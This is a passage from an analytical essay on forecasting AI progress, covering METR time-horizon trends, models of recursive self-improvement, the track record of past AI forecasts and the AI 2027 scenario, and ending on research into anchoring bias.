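Forecasters who do consider how capable AI has become often extend a trend, and a small change in the growth rate can greatly change the result. The best-known example is the trend in AI models' 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tested leading models from 2019 to 2025 on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long skilled people needed for most of them. They fitted a curve to each model's results and estimated time horizons of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025). On average, the time horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days).

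In its *Time Horizon 1.1* update, METR (2026) revised the set of tasks and estimated doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The table applies the three rates to a starting time horizon of 16 hours. Reaching the target of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, takes almost exactly seven doublings.

| Doubling time | Time to reach 2,000 hours | Time horizon after four years |
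|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 years | about 1.4 million hours |
| 131 days | 2.5 years | about 36,000 hours |
| 207 days | 3.9 years | about 2,100 hours |

After four years, the fastest trend gives a time horizon of about 700 working years, and the slowest gives about one. The first figure comes from a rate that METR measured, but it shouldn't be taken literally.

The starting point is uncertain too. On its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a forecast that extends the trend from 16 hours starts at the limit of reliable measurement. The updated set has only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of them, relying on estimates for the rest. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described even this larger set as nearly saturated,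 with too few tasks that the best models couldn't do.

The measured growth rate also depends on which tasks the researchers choose. The old set gave a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023, and the new set gave 131 days. The new tasks made the trend steeper by changing the estimates for the same models. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

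Researchers also cannot tell from the data how long the trend will last. METR uses an exponential curve because it fits the early results better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. But growth that will eventually level off also looks exponential at first. METR warns that if researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the early part alone, tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

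These problems are serious when forecasting what AI will be able to do on a given date, but less so when forecasting when it will reach a given level. In the table, the time horizons after four years differ by a factor of more than 600, but the times to reach a time horizon of 2,000 hours differ by a factor of only 2.3. Measurement errors also have less effect on the forecast date. If every time horizon were ten times too high, the date would be off by 3.3 doublings, which is about 10 months at the fastest rate and 23 months at the slowest.

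Kwa and colleagues rely on this when they say that, even if their measurements are wrong by a factor of ten, the trend implies that within a decade AI will do many software tasks that take people days or weeks. They trust the slope more than any single model's score because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's score together. They projected that AI would reach a time horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That three-year window is narrow enough to be useful for planning, as long as the trend continues and the results carry over to real work.

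### What if AI speeds up its own development?

A trend may not continue if AI changes the speed of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this is speeding up its work. It adds that a system able to design its own successor without human help is not inevitable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong the feedback from AI to AI research must be before progress accelerates by itself.

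Their basic model concerns algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power developers need to train a model of a given ability. By one simple measure, the computing power needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Past improvements in efficiency can make new ones harder or easier to find, and in most industries they make them harder. But greater efficiency also produces more capable AI, which can help researchers find further improvements.

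Economists measure the strength of such links by elasticity, the percentage change in a result when its cause rises by 1%. Let a be the elasticity of the pace of improvement to existing efficiency, b its elasticity to AI capability, and c the elasticity of capability to efficiency. If the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed, efficiency grows at an ever faster percentage rate when

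a + b × c > 1

If the total is 1, growth is exponential at a steady rate, and if it is below 1, growth slows. For example, with invented values of 0.4 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.8 for c, the total is 0.8, and progress gradually slows unless people or computing power are added. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and b rises to 0.8, the total is 1.04 and progress accelerates. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would then underestimate progress by a growing margin.

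Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close AI progress is to accelerating by itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. They calculate that this would happen if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at about 9%, and they think it has been rising.

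The 9% depends on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and people can misjudge this badly. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how useful current tools are, but it is a good reason not to rely on self-reports.

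Acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI makes only one more efficient. Even if the cost of that process falls to zero, the total only halves, and progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this brief acceleration a growth spurt. AI research could also run short of data or of computing power for experiments, and the supply of computing power may grow more slowly if electricity or money becomes scarce. And AI might become much better at improving algorithms, where success is easy to check, without improving as much at other work. Faster AI research would then bring AGI forward by less than the speed of the research suggests.

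Trend data may not reveal in time which of these is happening. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the same feedback differently, gives a theoretical reason. In its model, a system can start to amplify its own progress before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can also be rapid without this amplification. The drop in METR's doubling time from 131 to 89 days therefore doesn't show which is happening. Sarma and colleagues add that the acceleration could happen inside AI companies before outsiders see new products.

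Forecasters can respond by measuring and predicting the strength of the feedback. They could estimate the probability that the gain per point will pass 15% by a certain year, then give separate timelines for the cases where it does and doesn't. AI companies could make this much easier by publishing how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research spending, and what share of their technical advances AI produces.

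The range is still wide. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, say in a note for METR (2026) that their estimates are a loose first draft. They don't find the evidence for any possible bottleneck overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Can a forecast change its own outcome?

Forecasts can also feed back into AI development, because investors, researchers and governments read them and act on them. Predicting an eclipse doesn't change when it occurs. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic AI forecasts can attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones can reduce investment. A forecast of rapid progress can also lead governments to impose rules that slow it down.

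Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he later revised this to every two years. The American semiconductor industry then used the trend as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped companies and governments coordinate their research and investment. Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Each company expected its competitors to keep up with the trend and had to do the same or fall behind.

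A forecaster's record is harder to interpret when forecasts can affect what happens. A forecast may come true partly because people believed it, and a warning may turn out false because people heeded it. Under a Brier score, the forecast counts as a success and the warning as a failure, even if the warning was more valuable.

Progress in computer chips became easier to predict because people believed Moore's law. When companies organise their work around a forecast date, the date helps predict what they will do. But no roadmap could have kept chips improving if engineers had run out of ways to make components smaller.

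A forecaster can also allow for the public's reaction in advance. Suppose a government's response to forecasts makes the real chance of AGI by 2035 equal to 50% minus half the published probability. A forecast of 50% would then lower the real chance to 25%, and a forecast of 10% would lower it to 45%. A forecast of 33% would still be right after the government reacted, because the real chance would also be 33%. But nobody knows how governments and investors will react to forecasts about AI. Forecasters can instead say what they expect under each of several policies, as Sarma and colleagues recommend. This is also more useful to a government, which needs to know how its own choices would change the outcome.

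### Is AGI a single threshold?

The other arguments depend on there being a definite event to forecast. Some AI researchers doubt that there is one, because AI systems are much better at some tasks than others. A system might write software like an expert but fail at simple physical reasoning. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a system that outperforms people in 80% of fields. It could be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% involve.

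This unevenness shows up even within one kind of work. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, when the model's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon is an average over tasks that take people about the same time but vary in difficulty for AI.

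Some researchers also suspect that the field lacks shared standards for what counts as evidence about general intelligence. If they are right, more data alone may not settle the field's disputes.

Some definitions of AGI are still meaningful when AI's abilities are uneven. If AGI means doing every task at least as well as a human expert, it arrives when AI reaches that level on the last task. A definition based on "most economically valuable work" is vaguer because people can disagree about how to count work, but a forecaster can choose a rule for counting and state it.

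Forecasters can also follow several measurable trends without deciding what AGI is, and some have been remarkably regular. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. As developers have increased computing power and data by several orders of magnitude, models' prediction error has fallen along a smooth curve. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power as a highly robust signal, though they warn that computing power is necessary but not sufficient for greater capability.

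Capabilities have also followed regular trends. Kwa and colleagues found that models' time horizons doubled every 204 days at an 80% success rate and every 207 days at a 50% rate, although the horizons were four to six times shorter at 80%. They also found that models did worse on messier tasks, which looked more like real work, than on tidier ones, but improved at a similar rate on both.

METR found similar exponential trends in subjects outside software, but with very different time horizons. If the time horizon for one kind of work is a thousand times shorter than for another, the first is about ten doublings behind. At the doubling times in the table, that is a delay of 2.4 to 5.6 years, if both improve at the same rate. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so AI could pass the human level in different jobs years apart.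 A forecaster could therefore give a date for each kind of work, which would be more informative than a single date for AGI.

A smooth trend can produce what looks like a sudden jump. Suppose a task has ten steps and fails if any one goes wrong. An AI system that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 98% it succeeds 82% of the time. A user who sees only whether the task was finished might think the ability appeared suddenly. Sarma and colleagues cite research which found that some apparent leaps in AI ability disappear when researchers use a measure that gives credit for gradual improvement.

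These trends are regular, but they are limited evidence about AGI. METR's tasks, unlike most jobs, have clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. In a follow-up study, METR found that AI performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Trends can show how fast AI is improving at what researchers measure, but a forecaster still has to judge how much of the remaining progress towards AGI depends on abilities they don't measure.

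### Why doesn't ignorance of the date make AGI distant?

The difficulty of predicting when AGI will arrive is not evidence that it is far away, though people often take it to be.

Suppose two forecasters both give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The first puts about two-thirds of the probability within 5 years of that date, and the second, who is less sure, puts two-thirds within 20 years of it. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the first forecaster gives AGI about a 0.1% chance of arriving by 2035, and the second gives it 23%. The less certain forecaster must therefore take early arrival much more seriously. But that forecaster also gives AGI a 23% chance of arriving after 2065, so being uncertain is not a reason to favor early dates.

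The long history of failure is weaker evidence for a late date than it seems, because it should greatly change the forecast only of someone who expected quick success. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success in the next year falls from 1/2 to 1/66 after 64 years of failure. Under Davidson's central assumption, it falls only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who starts at 1/300 expects to wait about 300 years for even odds, and 64 years without AGI would hardly surprise them.

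Davidson concludes that, in his framework, a probability below about 5% for AGI by 2036 comes mainly from what the forecaster believed before AI research began. Such a person must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. That belief may be reasonable, but it needs its own defence. Someone who says nobody can know when AGI will arrive but plans as though it can't arrive for 30 years is relying on a very confident forecast.

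## How have forecasts about AI turned out?

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but many narrower forecasts about AI can now be checked. In the famous failures, forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did, but forecasters in the last few years have more often underestimated its progress.

### Forecasts that came too early

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. He is better known for writing that machines would "be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early AI predictions, dates this to 1960, though people often give the date as 1965. Machines were nowhere near this in 1980 or 1985, so the forecast failed on either date.

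But Simon claimed less than the quotation suggests. In the same passage he expected people to keep operating earth-moving equipment and doing jobs that depend on face-to-face contact, because machines would have the smallest advantage there. He thought machines would be able to do every job but wouldn't always be cheaper than people, so he probably wasn't predicting high-level machine intelligence.

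Another well-known quotation may be false. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, also a founder of the field, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky said the reporter had made this up, and Muehlhauser found several plain errors in the article. But Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

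In 1959, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1970, he expected a machine far cleverer than any human around 1994, give or take ten years. The two targets differ a little, but after eleven years of research the expected wait had grown from about 20 years to about 24.

These men were more optimistic than many of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years. The largest group, 42%, correctly thought they would take more than 50 years. Muehlhauser also found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered how badly the early forecasts had failed.

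Prominent people have made similar mistakes more recently. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later, hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists. Hinton's forecast was about how well AI would perform, but his advice also assumed that hospitals would then stop needing radiologists. Hospitals would still need them if software could read scans well but couldn't do the rest of the job.

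In 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, predicted that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts about that year, rates this "mostly false" but adds that AI's uneven abilities make the claim hard to judge. The review also covers the forecaster Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are famous unsolved mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. No model solved one that year, so his Brier score was 0.36.

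McLau's forecast may have been close. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these problems, although mathematicians may need years to validate it. If the proof holds, his forecast was about nine months too early, while the median date given by AI researchers surveyed in December 2024, around 2054, was decades too late. Scoring the forecasts only as right or wrong at the end of 2025 would have favoured the researchers.

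### The 2022 tournament

The best record of forecasts that put events too late is from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Together they answered 172 questions, working partly in teams that tried to change each other's minds. They had incentives to be accurate and to argue well. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved.

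Four of the 38 concerned landmark results in AI. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
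| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The two averages cover only these four results, though people often quote them as a summary of everything the tournament asked about AI. If each of the four is treated as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' average Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is about 0.58, both much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

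The four errors count less against the forecasters than four unrelated errors would, because all of them came from underestimating how quickly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would improve. The tournament also closed a month before ChatGPT's launch. Still, participants had months to think and good reasons to try, and both groups thought the Olympiad result very unlikely less than three years before it happened.

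The participants made the opposite mistake about green technology, where they expected too much progress, so they weren't simply cautious about new technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

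Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who always predicted no change would have scored well overall but been badly wrong about the AI tests, and so would have missed the most important development.

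### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly recruited through its newsletter and social media, to forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. They tended to be early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

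| Measure | When asked | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
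| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The starting figures for SWE-bench and FrontierMath are a little misleading, because OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey. That raised the scores to about 72% and 24%, and some respondents knew this. But the FrontierMath score then rose by another two-thirds, and the forecast for it was still almost exactly right.

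Respondents did worst on the questions about public concern, which they expected to be three times as high as it was, and revenue, which they expected to be half as high. The survey's revenue figure was already out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the true figure of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

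They also underestimated one of the risks. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers from "medium" to "high" during the year. OpenAI did raise it. Many respondents had thought AI wouldn't be able to give amateurs meaningful help.

The forecasts for 2026 come mainly from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of the panel's forecasts with events up to October 2026. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined the panel in August 2025, so he was also scoring his own forecasts.

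Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The information needed for a better forecast was available, because AI Digest's respondents had correctly predicted the 2025 score months before Todd and the panel predicted a lower score for the end of 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

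Most panellists expected AI's time horizon at an 80% success rate to be three hours at the end of 2026, but it passed that in April. Todd had said six hours, which looked about right in October. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a yearly rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. The panel came closer on the share of work tasks that people would do with AI's help by the end of 2025, forecasting 4% when the true figure was 5.7%.

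Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI, superforecasters most of all. The evidence supports this for the measures he discusses, but he chose them, and they are mostly test scores and revenue. Several of the forecasts also had more than two months left when he scored them. By October, a score may already have passed the level forecast for the end of the year, which proves the forecast too low, but a forecast can't be proved too high until December, so scoring early finds more underestimates than overestimates. Todd acknowledges that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out too high.

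He judges that the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and suggests that readers should have expected anything promised in six months to take six to eighteen months. That delay is only a year at most, but it could triple the promised wait. If the same ratio applied to longer forecasts, something promised in five years could take fifteen.

Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. This was an easier forecast, because an economy usually changes little in 18 months. Capabilities advanced faster than forecasters expected, but the economic forecasts were still right, so anyone who had inferred an early economic upheaval from the test scores would have been mistaken.

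### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most detailed public account of rapid AI progress that people can already check. Its lead author, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote it with Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The story follows an invented company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025. OpenBrain's AI systems take over its programming in early 2027, then its research, and by the end of that year they are far better than people at everything.

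Many readers took *AI 2027* seriously because of an essay that Kokotajlo, one of its authors, had written in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by another co-author, says he got nearly everything right. The exceptions included American limits on chip exports to China and AI's first win over people at the board game Diplomacy, which both came in 2022, years earlier than he expected. AI propaganda also increased less than he predicted. A five-year forecast this good is impressive, but many people were writing about the future of AI in 2021, and readers remember Kokotajlo partly because he turned out to be right.

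*AI 2027* is a scenario, but it contains dated predictions that people can score like a forecast. Lifland said in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), an AI safety podcast, that the authors wanted it to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, but also gives readers something definite to check.

AI 2027 depicts AGI arriving in a year close to its authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely. They never said that AGI would probably arrive by then. The mode can come well before the median, the date by which a forecaster thinks AGI is 50% likely. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later decades. Their mode is 2027, but their median is 2029, and they see a 75% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2027.

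According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspaper reports in early 2026 mistakenly compared the authors' old mode with a new median, which made their change of mind look larger than it was. The table gives their actual medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

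| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Between 2021 and 2025, Lifland's median moved nearly 30 years earlier. He says he and other forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, the same tests that surprised the tournament's participants. Both authors then moved to later dates during 2025. Lifland's reasons included corrections to their model and METR's finding that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down.

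In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their median forecasts for AGI about a year and a half earlier, reversing a previous shift toward later dates. They also gave earlier dates for an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it for programming. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

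One reason was that METR's measured time horizons were growing faster than the authors had assumed, doubling about every four months by their new estimate instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, a judgement he made because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. At a steady doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

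By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Kokotajlo had become more confident because extending trends in time horizons, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers gave him similar dates. But he had guessed important values in all three calculations, so they are not independent confirmation. Lifland remained much less certain, giving a 10% chance that the milestone would come by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

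### How fast reality has moved compared with AI 2027

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project checked the predictions for 2025 in its AI 2027 scenario. For each numerical prediction, it calculated how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace of progress at about 65% of the scenario's.

The single figure combines very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

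The overall figure also depends on how the authors combined the results. Averaging all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The authors instead gave each category equal weight, because they consider computing power a less direct sign of progress. This method gave a lower score, which is reassuring because they were assessing their own work.

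Time horizons grew at about the pace of a typical run of the 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace shown in the published graph, which contained an error. People who had planned by the graph would have expected faster progress than occurred.

A post on the blog Second Thoughts drew attention to the lowest figure, 17%, for how much AI was speeding up AI research. The forecasters replied that this didn't mean progress was only 17% as fast as expected. They had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, so by their new estimate AI was helping about as much at the end of the year as the scenario had assumed it was at the start. But this measure matters most to the scenario, because OpenBrain reaches superhuman AI so quickly only by using AI to speed up its research.

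In August the authors raised their overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may have come from removing the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had included the slow SWE-bench result, and some predictions about computing power. Actual revenue has since moved ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario's leading company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

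The predictions about politics and security have been less accurate. In the scenario, China combines its AI companies in a national project in mid-2026, but Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of this. They also judged that the leading American companies hadn't reached the level of security that OpenBrain has in the scenario. The largest error in these predictions was about public concern, which had not grown at all according to one survey. The lead between American companies was also smaller than predicted, at two months or less instead of three to nine.

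The scenario has therefore predicted the direction of AI development well but somewhat overestimated its speed. Its boldest claim, that AI will go from automating programming to surpassing people at everything within a year, cannot be tested yet because AI hasn't reached the programming milestone.

Later tests may be harder to interpret. Since August the authors have said that their dates assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow AI development down, the milestones could come late without showing that the forecasts were wrong. This assumption reasonably separates technology from politics, but a planner who needs to know what will happen also has to estimate the chance of a slowdown.

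### What separated better forecasts from worse ones

Forecasters did best when they followed a measured trend and chose the right one. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, and his forecasts were too low. In AI Digest's survey, some people whose Cybench forecasts were too low had considered how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the trend in scores.

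How a forecaster extends a trend also matters. Todd says he hadn't appreciated that, at low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects two more percentage points each time will make forecasts that are far too low. But scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, and the forecasters who expected SWE-bench to keep climbing steeply from 72% were too optimistic.

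Knowledge of the subject may have helped less than the tournament's AI results suggest. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four AI outcomes, and were less wrong. But experts on climate technology were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, and their forecasts were further off. Specialists may simply expect more of their own technology than outsiders do, which makes their forecasts better only when the technology advances quickly. Two fields are too few to tell whether the AI experts understood something that the superforecasters missed.

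Across the tournament's questions as a whole, the median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, because people's errors partly cancel out. Taking the median doesn't help when nearly everyone makes the same mistake, as they did about the Mathematical Olympiad.

Views about the distant future made little difference to forecasting accuracy. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made bolder forecasts about 2025 than people who expected it later. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

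### Does success over a few years say anything about twenty?

A correct forecast about next year supports a long-range view only if people with a different long-range view would have forecast something else. Suppose a planner thinks AI is equally likely to progress quickly or slowly. If the fast view implied a 60% chance of some result in 2025 and the slow view implied 20%, seeing that result should raise the planner's confidence in the fast view from 50% to 75%. If both views implied 60%, the result shouldn't change the planner's confidence in either.

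Some disputes about AGI are of the second kind. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree less about how quickly test scores will rise than about whether the scores are a good measure of progress towards AGI. They could make identical forecasts for the next three years, and so be equally accurate, while still disagreeing by decades about when AGI will arrive.

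The tournament's results are consistent with this. Participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with the probabilities they gave for various catastrophes by 2100. Planners therefore can't settle a disagreement about the long run by checking whose short-run forecasts were most accurate.

Short-range errors can still be strong evidence against a particular long-range forecast. Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median date for "advanced AI" was 2060 among the tournament's superforecasters and 2046 among its AI experts. To qualify, a system had to answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, pass a two-hour conversation test and learn a classic video game quickly. Participants had badly underestimated progress on MMLU, which also tests knowledge across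 many fields, so their dates for advanced AI were probably too late as well.

The same errors are weaker evidence about AI that can replace human labour at low cost, because such AI also depends on abilities that the tests didn't measure. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave such AI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. But the superforecasters' answers depended on how the question was asked. About 26% of them gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, while 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years (by 2072). Two extra years can't explain the difference, so the superforecasters probably didn't have settled views about such distant dates.

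More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, when its forecasts will be eight years old. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, although only five of those experts answered.

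## How does anchoring distort forecasts and plans?

Superforecasters' answers to two nearly identical questions about AGI differed more than they should have. One possible reason is anchoring, in which a number or picture already in mind pulls a later estimate toward it. Psychologists have produced this effect even with numbers that people could see were random.

Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe the best-known demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of participants and asked whether African countries made up a higher or lower percentage of the United Nations than the number on the wheel. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

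Researchers can measure the strength of the pull with an anchoring index, which divides the gap between the two median estimates by the gap between the two anchors:

(45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 20/55 = 0.36

The anchoring index is 0 when the anchor has no effect and 1 when estimates move as far as the anchor does. Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced the index in 1995 and found an average of about 0.5 over a set of general-knowledge questions.

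An anchor can also come from a person's own thinking. Tversky and Kahneman gave school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave others the same numbers in the opposite order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the first group and 512 for the second, and the correct answer is 40,320. The students had time for only the first few steps, so those who began with small numbers gave lower estimates.

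### Two explanations

Tversky and Kahneman thought people start at the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. This describes some cases well, such as when Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich asked Americans what year George Washington became president. Many people start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and know the answer must be later. They tend to stop at a year that seems plausible but is well before the correct answer, 1789.

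Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed instead that people who compare a quantity with an anchor briefly consider whether the anchor could be right, and so recall facts that fit it. They asked one group whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 140, and another whether he died before or after the age of 9. The first group then guessed on average that he lived to about 67, and the second guessed about 50. Someone who worked down from 140 and stopped at the first believable age should have guessed nearer 100, so slow adjustment doesn't explain this result easily. But Adam Harris and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had repeatedly failed to replicate a key result behind the selective-recall theory. Selective recall and slow adjustment may both occur, in different situations.

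The two explanations of anchoring suggest different remedies. If people stop adjusting too soon, getting them to adjust further should help. If the anchor mainly brings to mind evidence that supports it, they need to look for evidence against it.

### Where the effect is strong and where it fades

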